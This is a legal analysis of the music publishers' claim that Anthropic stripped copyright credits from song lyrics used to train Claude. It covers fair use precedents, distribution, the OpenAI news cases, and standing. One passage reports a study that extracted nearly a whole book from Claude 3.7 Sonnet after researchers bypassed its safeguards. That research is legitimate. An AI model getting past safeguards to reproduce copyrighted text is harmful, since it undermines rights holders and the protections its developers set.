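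A similar argument applies to the publishers. If Claude had learned the lyrics and their notices together, it might have ended a song with "© Sony Music Publishing", a clue to where the words came from. Removing the notices before training makes such clues rarer. However, a publisher's employee would recognize a well-known chorus without the notice, and the publishers easily identified the outputs they are suing over as theirs.

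The photographers in *Stevens* lost partly because they couldn't show that they used metadata to catch infringers. The music publishers would have a much stronger case if they showed that they use credits to find unlicensed lyrics, or that missing credits delayed their discovery of what Anthropic had done. In the public parts of their case, they argue more about the value of credits than about using them to detect copying.

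Removing credits from training text also may not have the effect Judge Lee described. Claude can learn who wrote "American Pie" from encyclopedia articles and interviews, and the Concord I plaintiffs accepted that it sometimes credits lyrics. A model trained on pages that keep their credits may also still reproduce lyrics without them. The publishers could test this by training two small models on the same lyrics pages, one with the credits left in and one with them removed. If both models omitted the credits equally often, the second step of Judge Lee's inference would be doubtful.

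### What Anthropic knew in 2021 and later

The publishers must show knowledge at the time of the removal or distribution, which is difficult for the earliest events. When staff compared Newspaper and jusText in mid-2021, Anthropic was a few months old and Claude's first public release was almost two years away. The publishers have to argue that the staff already had reason to know that a future product would reproduce lyrics, that the lyrics would lack credits because of the extraction tool, and that this would hide infringement. Each step is plausible for people who understood memorization as well as Mann and Kaplan did, but a jury might hesitate to accept all three based on a conversation about page clutter.

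The publishers can also cite the book downloads as background. Sony Music Publishing (2026) and its co-plaintiffs allege that Mann personally used BitTorrent to download and upload millions of pirated books. Judge Alsup found in *Bartz* that Mann downloaded at least five million books from the pirate library Library Genesis in June 2021, knowing they were pirated. Mann allegedly rejected jusText that same month. This makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that no one there was thinking about infringement. But the extraction tools were for web pages, and there is no public evidence that the staff connected the two projects.

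The publishers' case is stronger for later versions of Claude. The Concord I complaint, filed in October 2023, alleged that Claude was reproducing the plaintiffs' lyrics and that Anthropic had removed CMI from them. If Anthropic kept using tools that dropped notices from newly collected lyrics pages, it did so after a detailed warning. If it assembled a new corpus for each later model, as Sony and Warner Chappell allege, many of the removals would have come after that warning. What Mann meant by "junk" in 2021 matters much less for those removals.

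The publishers would need to prove that new removals took place. If Anthropic reused pages it had cleaned in 2021, it removed the CMI then, and what it learned two years later can't establish the knowledge that section 1202(b)(1) requires.

An opponent's warning also doesn't prove that the opponent is right. Anthropic has argued throughout that training on lyrics is fair use, and since June 2025 it has been able to cite Judge Alsup's ruling that training on books was fair use. It could argue that, because it had good reason to think its copying was lawful, it had no reasonable grounds to know that missing credits would conceal an infringement. This argument is more promising for training than for word-for-word lyrics in Claude's replies, which Alsup's ruling didn't cover.

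## Whether fair use defeats the claim

Anthropic's simpler answer about what it knew is that if copying the lyrics was fair use, there was no infringement to conceal, so nobody at the company could have known that the missing credits would conceal one. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria accepted this argument in *Kadrey v. Meta* and ended a CMI claim much like Count IV. Judge Lee has heard the fair use dispute over lyrics in Concord I but hasn't ruled on it. If she finds that both the training and Claude's outputs are fair use, little of Count IV is likely to survive.

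### How the argument works

The second half of double scienter always refers to an infringement, and section 107 of the copyright statute provides that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". Someone who removes a credit purely in the course of a fair use therefore has no infringement to help or hide. Suppose a critic copies two verses of "Harbour Road" from a lyrics page to analyze them line by line, and deletes "Lyrics © Example Songs". If her quotation is fair use, the deletion doesn't violate section 1202(b), even if she hoped Example Songs would never see the review.

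Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A use with a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair. Judges apply the factors to each use separately, so training on a lyric could be fair even if printing it for a user is not. It therefore matters for Count IV which use the missing credits allegedly concealed.

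### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books, which Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Chhabria dismissed an early version of the CMI claim in 2023. The authors revived it in January 2025, after learning in discovery how Meta had prepared the books. They alleged that Meta's engineers used scripts to delete copyright lines from the e-books, and that Meta knew Llama was prone to reproducing such lines unless Meta removed them.

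In March 2025, Judge Chhabria let the section 1202(b)(1) claim in Kadrey v. Meta go ahead. He thought it was reasonable, though not an especially strong inference, that Meta had removed the notices so that Llama wouldn't print them and reveal what it had been trained on. Seven months later, Judge Lee drew nearly the same inference about Anthropic.

Judge Chhabria had already ruled for Meta on 25 June, holding that its copying was fair use on the evidence the authors had given him. He thought the most important question was whether large numbers of machine-written books would hurt the market for human-written ones, and the authors had offered almost no evidence on it. He also said that training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Two days later he granted Meta summary judgment on the CMI claim in a three-page order.

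In that order, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that deleting the notices couldn't have helped any infringement, because fair use made Meta's copying lawful. He cited *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that the law authorizes fair use and doesn't merely excuse it. That holding makes it hard to argue that a fair use is still an infringement for the purposes of section 1202.

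He also reasoned that Congress would hardly have protected people who make fair use of a work, only to make them liable for removing "some boilerplate in doing so". He added that because removing CMI willfully and for commercial purposes can be a crime, the authors' reading could make someone a criminal for assisting a lawful act.

### Objections to the ruling

The Third Circuit sent *Murphy*, the case about the magazine photograph of two radio hosts, back to the New Jersey trial court. In January 2015, that court held that a plaintiff could sue under section 1202(b) even if the defendant removed the CMI to make a fair use. The court pointed out that the statute doesn't require the removal to result in an infringement. It also reasoned that a person can "enable" an infringement passively, and can intend to help with one that never happens.

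Judge Chhabria accepted that an infringement need not have taken place, but he answered that a fair use isn't an infringement even when the defendant completes it. A man who strips the credits from "Harbour Road" for a bootlegger may be liable even if the police arrest the bootlegger before he prints anything, because the printing would have been unlawful. If the man strips them for a critic whose review is fair use, there is no infringement even if the critic finishes the review.

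The publishers could raise a harder objection, that a court should judge the defendant's mental state at the time he removes the CMI, and in 2021 no court had held that training a language model on copyrighted text was fair use. That would not be enough, because the statute requires knowledge, or grounds for it, and nobody can know that a deletion will conceal an infringement if the act it conceals is lawful. An engineer who wrongly thought that training was illegal had a mistaken belief about the law, not knowledge of an infringement.

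The objection is stronger when the defendant's plans changed. If Anthropic expected in 2021 that Claude would reproduce whole songs for users, and later added guardrails that stopped most of this, the publishers could rely on the infringement Anthropic expected at the time. A ruling that training was fair use wouldn't cover those expected outputs.

Judge Chhabria also left open whether fair use defeats a CMI claim when the user wrongly thought his use was illegal. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, an infringer who reasonably believed that his use was fair did not infringe willfully. Judge Chhabria concluded that a use that really is fair should also rule out the intent needed for a CMI claim, "at least" where the user believed it was fair. The publishers could raise the open question if they found messages in which Anthropic's staff called training on lyrics illegal, but the messages they quote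 about illegality mostly concern pirated books.

The publishers could also argue from the statute's text that section 1201, on digital locks, expressly preserves fair use as a defense to infringement, while section 1202 has no matching sentence. However, Judge Chhabria held that without an infringement the authors couldn't prove part of their CMI claim. He didn't treat fair use as a defense to that claim, so his ruling doesn't depend on an exception in section 1202.

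His order doesn't bind Judge Lee because they sit on the same court, but she will probably find it persuasive, since it follows from the wording of two sections of the statute and from *Lenz*, which does bind her. The publishers have a better chance of avoiding the ruling, by identifying an infringement that fair use doesn't cover, than of persuading her to reject it.

### Can the pirated library supply the infringement?

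According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup held on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained Claude on them and when it turned purchased print copies into a digital library. He held that using pirated books to build the library was not fair use. The *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes a central collection that Anthropic meant to keep "forever" and from which it selected books for training.

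The judge didn't decide any CMI claim. He also didn't rule on copying in Claude's replies, because the authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, as the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* notes.

Judge Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, while Judge Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use. If Judge Lee follows Judge Alsup, Anthropic could win on training and still have infringed by acquiring and keeping songbooks. The publishers would still have to connect that infringement to the missing credits.

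That connection is weak. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say Anthropic cleans its text to hide "its underlying infringement", and most of the details they give concern web pages. Suppose Anthropic torrented a songbook containing the song "Harbour Road", and separately scraped the lyrics from a website and deleted the copyright notice. If it had kept the notice, Claude might have printed "Lyrics © Example Songs" at the end of a reply. A user would have learned that Claude had probably been trained on the song, but not that Anthropic had a pirated songbook on its servers.

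Judge Chhabria rejected a closer connection in a footnote to his CMI order. He hadn't decided whether Meta also distributed the authors' books while torrenting them, or whether that would be fair use. He wrote that the CMI claim would fail even if Meta had infringed in that way, because there was no evidence that a copyright line in Llama's output would reveal file sharing over a torrent network. The notices in that case had at least come from the pirated books, while most of the missing credits in Count IV allegedly came from other files.

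Anthropic also denies using the torrented books to train its commercial Claude models. The publishers answer that this denial depends on a narrow meaning of "training". They allege that at least one commercial Claude learned from text written by a research model that had been trained on the pirated books, and that such a model also gave feedback to a commercial Claude. To use this for Count IV, they would need to show that Anthropic removed notices from the songbook text and that the notices might otherwise have passed through the research model into Claude's replies, but they don't allege that sequence.

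The library theory is more promising when applied to scraped text, which the publishers say the central library also holds. They say Anthropic removes credits partly to make copyrighted works harder to identify within its training corpus. If keeping scraped lyrics indefinitely is an infringement, the missing credits and the infringement would at least concern copies of the same web pages. *Bartz* doesn't settle whether keeping them infringes. Judge Alsup accepted permanent storage of books that Anthropic had bought but objected to copies it had pirated. A page that Musixmatch displays to everyone under license, but whose terms allegedly forbid scraping, doesn't fit neatly into either group. The publishers would also still have to explain from whom removing the credits hid the files, since no outsider could see them.

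The publishers have some evidence that Anthropic was secretive. In a 2024 planning document about scanning and destroying second-hand books, staff wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." But Judge Alsup held that scanning purchased books was fair use, and a company may hide something lawful for commercial reasons or to avoid bad publicity.

Another plaintiff has pleaded a more direct link, alleging in a *Complaint* (2026) filed against Anthropic on 4 May that the company stripped CMI from the pirated materials themselves. Sony and Warner Chappell could amend Count IV to say the same about their songbooks, if they can find facts to support it. The amendment would help with only part of their catalog, because the torrenting counts cover far fewer songs than Count IV.

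### The fair use dispute in Concord I

The ruling most likely to shape this part of Count IV will come from Concord I. When Judge Lee refused the publishers a preliminary injunction in that case in March 2025, she called it an open question whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*). She also declined to define a licensing market for AI training while that question was unsettled.

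Universal, Concord and ABKCO argue that all four fair use factors favor them. In their motion, they rely heavily on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a magazine's use of an Andy Warhol portrait based on a photograph of Prince. They read it to mean that a use isn't transformative merely because the result looks or sounds different, and that a court must weigh any new purpose against the commercial nature of the use. They say Anthropic copied the lyrics so that Claude could supply them, as licensed lyrics sites do. They also argue that songs are creative works at the core of copyright and that Anthropic took all or nearly all of each one.

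The publishers make three arguments about market harm: Claude's copies replace licensed lyrics, its "new" songs compete with human ones, and unlicensed training deprives the publishers of fees that other AI companies pay. Judge Chhabria said the second argument could defeat fair use with better evidence. He and Judge Alsup rejected the third in their own cases.

Anthropic answers that it trained Claude on the lyrics, along with billions of other copyrighted works, for a transformative purpose. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic also quoted Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement counts against Universal on market harm, though it concerned royalties at the time, and the plaintiffs argue that they only need to show likely harm if the practice became widespread. They point to AI-generated songs crowding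 streaming services and charts.

In September Anthropic said it had needed essentially all the text publicly available on the web and had collected lyrics only as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Anthropic wants Judge Lee to assess training separately from outputs. The byproduct argument helps Anthropic on the question of what it knew but is riskier for fair use. The plaintiffs reply, in a brief summarized by PayAuthors, that a company with no particular need for their lyrics had no justification under *Warhol* for taking them. They also distinguish *Bartz* and *Kadrey* on the ground that those cases lacked infringing outputs or enough evidence of market harm.

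Judge Lee heard the motions for a full day on 21 October 2026. She appeared open to Anthropic's defense, according to Law360, and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that she did not rule that day.

At a second hearing, on 30 October, she was less receptive. She made the "slippery" remark there, and Law360 reports that the unclear output categories were an "overarching concern" for her. Her remarks at the two hearings are compatible, since she may be willing to accept training and some kinds of output as fair while wanting to know exactly which outputs Anthropic is defending. Judges often test arguments that they later accept, so neither hearing reliably predicts the result.

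Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no decision on either side's motion. Judge Lee's dismissal of claims on 4 November was in Concord II, on a separate motion. Ownership disputes could delay a decision. BMG says that some of its songs overlap with those in the two Concord cases. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Judge Lee asked the parties whether she could rule on summary judgment before resolving ownership.

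The decision will also not cover the pirated library. The judge refused to let the plaintiffs add torrenting claims to Concord I because they had failed to investigate the torrenting in time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*.

Sony and Warner Chappell aren't parties to Concord I, so a win for Anthropic there wouldn't bind them. They could offer better evidence of market harm, including their own agreements with AI companies that compete with Anthropic. But the same judge would be deciding the same question about the same models, so the publishers would need to give her a good reason to reach a different answer. A loss in Concord I could bind Anthropic, because courts sometimes prevent a defendant from rearguing an issue it has fully litigated and lost.

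### What each result would leave of Count IV

If Judge Lee finds that both the training and the outputs are fair use, the main theory of Count IV fails under *Kadrey*. Anthropic allegedly removed the credits to keep Claude from printing them and exposing the copying, but the copying and the outputs would both be lawful. The publishers could rely instead on the pirated library, the storage of scraped lyrics, or outputs that Anthropic expected in 2021 but later prevented. The pirated library lacks a link to the missing credits, and the other two theories would require rulings that no court has yet made. The publishers could also point to a user who sells T-shirts printed with lyrics from Claude, but under *Stevens* they would need evidence that Anthropic had reason to expect such infringement as a probable result of removing the credits.

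If training is fair use but some outputs infringe, part of Count IV could survive. The removal and the infringement don't have to happen at the same time, so removing a notice from the corpus in 2021 could help conceal an unlawful copy that Claude produces in 2026. But the publishers would have to change their theory slightly. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* alleged that the missing notices hid Meta's training on copyrighted books. If training is lawful, hiding it doesn't conceal infringement, so the publishers must show that the missing credits conceal or assist the copying in Claude's replies.

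This would probably shrink the claim greatly. There would be no infringement for a song that Claude has never reproduced and that nobody had reason to expect it to reproduce. Tens of thousands of songs are at issue, and a model is much more likely to have memorized a famous chorus than an obscure album track. The publishers would have to address the issue song by song, or find a sampling method that Judge Lee accepts.

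Judge Lee's comment about mash-ups could cause the publishers further trouble. Missing credits are most likely to deceive a user who asked for a new song, as in the "American Pie" example. If she holds that mixed or "new" lyrics are fair use but word-for-word copies on request are not, the outputs that best fit the concealment theory would be lawful, and missing credits on the infringing copies would conceal little from users who had asked for those lyrics. The publishers could avoid this problem by finding a long verbatim passage inside a supposedly original song, which is hardly a mash-up and would be harder for Anthropic to defend as fair use.

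If neither training nor outputs are fair use, Anthropic has no fair use defense to Count IV. Copying any of the lyrics for training would be infringement, even if Claude has never reproduced them, so the claim could again cover every song on the list. Much of this would also be true if Judge Lee found training unfair because Claude's new songs flood the market, even if none of those songs copied an existing one.

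Anthropic could still argue that it had good reason to think training was lawful. The Ninth Circuit cases that Judge Chhabria cited offer some support, but they concern willfulness, which is harder for a plaintiff to prove than "reasonable grounds to know". The publishers could reply that a company that copies complete songs without a license while the law is unsettled has reasonable grounds to know that it may lose. Judge Lee would then have to decide whether knowing of a serious risk is enough, given that *Stevens* requires grounds to know the probable effect of removing the credits.

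## Lyrics passed on without their credits

Section 1202(b)(3) covers people who pass on works after somebody has removed the CMI. The publishers say Anthropic did this by giving lyrics to Claude's users, by copying datasets that other people had already cleaned, and by uploading songbooks over BitTorrent. Only the first allegation has much chance of succeeding, because copying a dataset makes Anthropic the recipient of the lyrics, not the distributor, and the publishers say the songbooks still had their credits.

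### How distribution differs from removal

A distributor can be liable even if someone else removed the copyright management information. Suppose a café owner watches a printer cut "Lyrics © Example Songs" off a page of "Harbour Road", then sells photocopies of the page without a license. Although her photocopies never had the notice, she could still violate section 1202(b)(3) because she knew about the removal and had reason to think it would hide her own infringement.

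The timing also helps the publishers, because liability under section 1202(b)(3) depends on what the distributor knew when it distributed the work. The October 2023 complaint in Concord I came too late to prove knowledge at the time of a 2021 removal, but well before any lyrics Claude gave a user in 2026.

The publishers have to prove that Anthropic distributed the lyrics and actually knew the copyright management information had been removed. "Reasonable grounds to know" is enough only for the connection with infringement.

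Congress didn't define "distribute" in section 1202. Courts have generally required a sale or other transfer of ownership that goes beyond displaying the work to the public. The text partly supports this reading, because section 1202(b)(3) also mentions public performance but not public display. In *FurnitureDealer.Net v. Amazon* (2022), a federal court in Minnesota held that Amazon hadn't distributed product descriptions merely by showing them on its website without their CMI.

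### The news publishers' claims against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who oversees the consolidated copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, has applied these rules to chatbots twice. He ruled on three of the suits in April 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025). In December he ruled on a fourth, brought by Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN. The claims against OpenAI came out like this:

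| Plaintiff | Removal, section 1202(b)(1) | Distribution, section 1202(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Dismissed, because it gave no details of how OpenAI removed CMI | Dismissed, because ChatGPT produced only excerpts |
| Daily News and seven other newspapers | Survived, because they alleged that OpenAI used Dragnet and Newspaper | Dismissed, because ChatGPT produced only excerpts |
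| Center for Investigative Reporting | Survived, with the most detailed account of the two tools | Dismissed, because no facts showed OpenAI giving copies to Microsoft |
| Ziff Davis | Survived, for the reasons given in April | Survived, because it alleged complete copies and a transfer of ownership |

Judge Stein also dismissed the April plaintiffs' CMI claims against Microsoft. He dismissed all of these claims without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could bring them again.

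The Times argued that OpenAI must have removed copyright management information (CMI) from Times articles during training, because ChatGPT reproduced passages without it. Judge Stein replied that the articles in the training data could have kept their CMI even if the excerpts lacked it. The same reasoning applies when Claude reproduces a lyric without the songwriter's name.

The Center for Investigative Reporting did better by alleging that OpenAI could have used Newspaper to save authors' names and titles but chose not to, because Dragnet usually couldn't extract them and OpenAI wanted consistent data. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music don't describe a comparable decision by Anthropic about songwriters' names.

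In April, Judge Stein assumed, without deciding, that ChatGPT's outputs might qualify as distribution. The Times and the Daily News group still lost because he read "copies of works" to mean works reproduced entirely or substantially. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone who posted a few block quotes from an article could be liable. The Times had attached more than 100 pages of examples, but nearly all broke off mid-sentence. Other passages in its complaint had often taken several prompts to obtain and came out in a different order from the article.

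The Center for Investigative Reporting argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had shared copies with each other. It relied on the companies' business relationship and on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data". Judge Stein thought Nadella was talking about what Microsoft could do without OpenAI. The Center hadn't said when, why or how OpenAI handed over any articles.

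OpenAI (2025) argued that Ziff Davis had likewise failed to allege either distribution or complete copies. Judge Stein (2025) disagreed on both points in *Opinion & Order*. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of outputs to users. OpenAI objected that a contract can't turn a display into a distribution, but the judge pointed out that people often transfer ownership by contract.

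OpenAI also said that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained the copied articles. Judge Stein found it plausible that ChatGPT had produced such copies for other people too, since it had done so for Ziff Davis.

Ziff Davis had a second example of distribution that didn't depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI had published a sample of its WebText training data on GitHub, under a license that let anyone copy or sell it. The sample allegedly contained hundreds of full copies of the text of Ziff Davis articles. Some of ChatGPT's outputs included links to the original articles, and OpenAI argued that the links were themselves CMI. The judge didn't need to decide that question because the WebText copies had no links.

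The ruling is therefore less helpful to Sony and Warner Chappell than the result suggests, because they don't allege that Anthropic published its pretraining data. It is also only one judge's view. Judge Rakoff (2025) in New York dismissed The Intercept's distribution claim under section 1202(b)(3) with prejudice, but allowed its removal claim against OpenAI.

The New York claims have since reached the summary judgment stage. OpenAI and Microsoft filed the *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (OpenAI, 2026) on 4 September. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes the CMI claim in that brief as a removal claim. OpenAI responds that raw web pages contain thousands of lines of code, and that a model trained on them would write code instead of prose.

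The news publishers reply that the extraction tools were designed to strip CMI, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November.

The Times and the newspapers may now have little chance of reviving their distribution claims. In August, Judge Stein refused to let them amend a different claim, for contributory infringement against Microsoft, because they had no good reason to amend it so late, according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026).

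### Does Claude distribute the lyrics it gives a user?

Judge Lee hasn't had to decide this. She let a similar claim go ahead in Concord I when Anthropic chose not to dispute distribution.

It shouldn't matter that each reply goes to one person, because section 1202(b)(3) doesn't contain the phrase "to the public", which limits copyright law's general distribution right. The harder question is whether Claude gives the user a copy or only displays one.

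The Ninth Circuit's 2007 decision in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* helps the publishers. The court held that Google hadn't distributed the full-size photographs in its image search, because it sent users only the address of each picture and other companies' computers supplied the picture. Anthropic's own computers send the lyrics. Anthropic could answer that Amazon also sent its product descriptions to every visitor's browser, and the Minnesota court still called that a display.

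Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music would have a better argument about Anthropic's business customers. The publishers describe how a customer's software sends a prompt to Anthropic and receives Claude's reply. The customer can then store the lyrics or put them in its own product, which seems much closer to receiving a copy than to viewing a screen.

The publishers could also strengthen the claim by quoting Anthropic's terms of service, if those terms give users ownership of outputs. Anthropic's lack of rights in the song wouldn't matter, because a person can own a copy of a song without owning the song itself, as someone who buys a songbook does.

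The publishers have been careless with their wording, though. In one paragraph they say that a word-for-word output violates their rights to "reproduce and display" the lyrics, leaving out distribution. They say elsewhere that Claude distributes lyrics, so the omission doesn't defeat their claim, but Anthropic will probably quote that paragraph.

Whether the user named the song matters to concealment but not to distribution. A bookseller distributes a book whether the customer asks for it by title or picks it off a shelf. But someone who asks for "Hallelujah" by name is unlikely to be deceived about where the words came from.

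OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar point in New York, where many of the prompts gave the article's title. They argued that users who wrote such prompts would know where the text came from, so the missing CMI had done no real harm. Judge Stein didn't accept this as a reason to dismiss the CMI claims, but he did rely on the wording of the prompts when he dismissed a separate claim that the companies were free-riding on the newspapers' reporting.

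The publishers have an advantage over newspapers in showing complete copies, because a lyric is often only a few hundred words long and Claude can give all of it in one reply. But users are most likely to get a whole lyric when they ask for it by name, and those users are the hardest to mislead about its source. Someone who asks for a new song and receives four lines of "American Pie" may well be misled, but under Judge Stein's test four lines aren't a copy of the work. Judge Lee isn't bound by that test, but if she adopts it, the publishers will need examples in which Claude presented most of an existing lyric as new.

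The Ninth Circuit's *GitHub* ruling is probably a bigger obstacle for the publishers than the meaning of "distribute". Anthropic can argue that a lyric Claude generates from its training is a new work that never contained CMI, as the court said of Copilot's code.

The publishers' best answer is to connect the output to an earlier removal of CMI. They allege that Anthropic knowingly trained Claude on lyrics without their CMI, expecting it to memorize the lyrics and repeat them without credits. On this theory, Claude's reply never had the credits itself but came from lyrics that originally did. *GitHub* doesn't clearly rule this out, because the programmers had forfeited their argument about how the companies prepared the training data.

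Unlike a photocopier, which reproduces the page in front of it, Claude predicts each word and may have learned the song from fifty pages, some with credits and some without. The publishers would have to prove that Anthropic removed the CMI from lyrics that Claude later reproduced. So for most songs, if the removal claim fails for lack of evidence, a distribution claim based on outputs will fail too.

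### What is known about Claude's lyric outputs

The publishers' most useful examples come from people outside the lawsuit. According to public filings in Concord I, Claude gave users word-for-word lyrics from songs that Sony or Warner Chappell own in part, including "Uptown Funk", "Redbone", "Stay", "Scars to Your Beautiful", "California Gurls" and "We Belong Together". It did the same with more than 100 works belonging to others. Anthropic therefore can't say, as OpenAI did, that only the plaintiffs' own side obtained such outputs. The publishers don't say in their complaint how much of each song Claude reproduced or whether the users had named the song.

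The publishers also describe records that Anthropic used for fine-tuning. In one exchange, a model gave the lyrics to Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah", and the reviewer preferred that reply to one with inaccurate words. This probably trained the model to quote songs accurately. The exchange is weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted the credits left out, since the publishers don't say that the reviewer rejected a version with Cohen's name in it.

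Anthropic's employees knew that Claude had memorized copyrighted text. According to the publishers, internal documents unsealed in *Bartz* say that Claude "reconstructs (copyrighted) training data with little prompting effort". They also say that Claude sometimes includes lyrics when users ask only for a song's chords, or for a new song on some topic.

The publishers cite a January 2026 study, *Extracting books from production language models*, in which Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested how much text from books four commercial models had retained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced as much as 95.8% of a book almost word for word, though only after the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without that step. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4% before refusing to continue.

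A model that can retain most of a novel can retain a song. But the researchers measured what they could extract with effort, while section 1202(b)(3) concerns what Anthropic actually distributed. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, also may not hold for later versions. In BMG's case, Anthropic has already asked Judge Lee to dismiss the claim over lyric outputs for newer versions of Claude, according to PayAuthors.

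The best public figure for ordinary use comes from OpenAI, whose expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the news publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

That figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots reproduce lyrics. People probably ask for the words of a song much more often than for the full text of an old news article, and a hit song appears on far more websites. According to the publishers, Anthropic's study of how people use Claude found requests to find, analyze or modify lyrics. Even at OpenAI's very low rate, a billion conversations would include about 1,200 reproductions.

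Rates can also change when a company adds filters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Sony and Warner Chappell will want similar logs from Anthropic, from before and after it strengthened its guardrails. Searching those logs for the songs on their list could show which lyrics Claude gave users, how complete they were and whether any credits came with them.

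### Datasets that others had already cleaned

The publishers also say that Anthropic distributed their works "by copying training datasets" that somebody had run through software that removes CMI. But when Anthropic downloaded The Pile, the distributors were the people who had put it online. Saving more copies on its own servers, or mixing the data for a new model, doesn't give anyone else a copy. If Anthropic then trained Claude on the dataset and Claude gave the lyrics to users, the distribution took place in those replies.

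To make this a separate claim, the publishers would need facts showing that Anthropic gave the files to someone outside the company. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, but the publishers don't allege that it gave either of them any lyrics, and the Center for Investigative Reporting's case involving Microsoft suggests that a business relationship alone won't be enough.

The publishers may have overlooked a better example in their own complaint. The fine-tuning exchange about "Hallelujah" seems to come from a dataset that Anthropic published on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Publishing a dataset is much closer than downloading The Pile to what OpenAI did with WebText. The publishers use the exchange to show that Anthropic trained its models to repeat lyrics, but they don't mention it in Count IV.

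The example has weaknesses. A model wrote the lyrics in that exchange, so Anthropic could rely on *GitHub* again. The publishers would need to check whether the whole song is there and whether the conversation names Cohen. Anthropic might also argue that the publishers are too late, because copyright claims have a three-year time limit and its paper about this training dates from April 2022. Judge Stein rejected a similar argument from OpenAI at the dismissal stage. He reasoned that the time limit ran from when the plaintiffs discovered the copying or should have discovered it, and that copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet.

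### Songbooks shared over BitTorrent

Torrenting is the clearest example of distribution in the complaint, because BitTorrent uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. The publishers say that others probably shared each pirated book thousands of times, but they would still need evidence of what Anthropic itself uploaded. If Anthropic sent each recipient only a few pieces of a songbook, it could argue that it never distributed a complete copy.

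The larger problem is that nobody seems to have removed the CMI, since the publishers say the songbooks carry it for each song. If Anthropic uploaded those books unchanged, it distributed the songs with their credits. That may well infringe copyright, as the publishers claim in Count I, but it doesn't violate section 1202(b)(3).

The publishers could avoid the contradiction by finding specific files that had lost their credits before Anthropic got them. They say the pirate libraries also held standalone sheet music, and whoever scanned a piece might have cropped off the notice at the bottom of the page. The publishers would still have to prove that Anthropic knew the notice had been removed. Benjamin Mann allegedly downloaded at least five million books at once, using a program that paused the download when his disk filled up, so he is unlikely to have noticed a missing copyright line in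 one piece of sheet music.

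## Whether missing credits injured the publishers

The publishers must also show that the missing credits, or the way Anthropic removed them, harmed them. In November 2024 a New York judge dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI because the two news sites suing hadn't shown that anyone outside the company saw their articles without credits. The Second Circuit revived the claim on 4 December 2026, reasoning that software which strips credits from an article may also make an unauthorized copy of it, and that this copying is enough of an injury to sue over. The same reasoning would probably allow Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music to satisfy this requirement. However, the ruling doesn't bind Judge Lee, and the missing credits alone may have harmed the publishers very little.

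### What the Constitution and the statute require

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A plaintiff therefore needs a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, as Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) explains. The defendant must also have caused the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it. Judges must check these requirements even if the defendant never raises them.

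The leading case on what "concrete" means is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people seek damages because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not, even though Congress had given them a right to sue, because the flags had stayed in TransUnion's own files. Under the resulting test, which Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) summarizes, the harm must be closely related to one that courts have traditionally recognized.

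Anthropic's training corpus is also a private file, so Anthropic could compare the publishers to those 6,332 people.

Section 1203(a) of the copyright statute separately allows "any person injured by a violation" of section 1202 to sue. A plaintiff can choose statutory damages without proving how much it lost, but the violation must still have injured it.

If the publishers fail the Article III test, Judge Lee has no power to decide Count IV. They couldn't take the claim to a state court, because only federal courts hear copyright claims. If they pass the Article III test but fail under section 1203(a), they lose the claim.

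### Two New York judges compare the harm to copyright infringement

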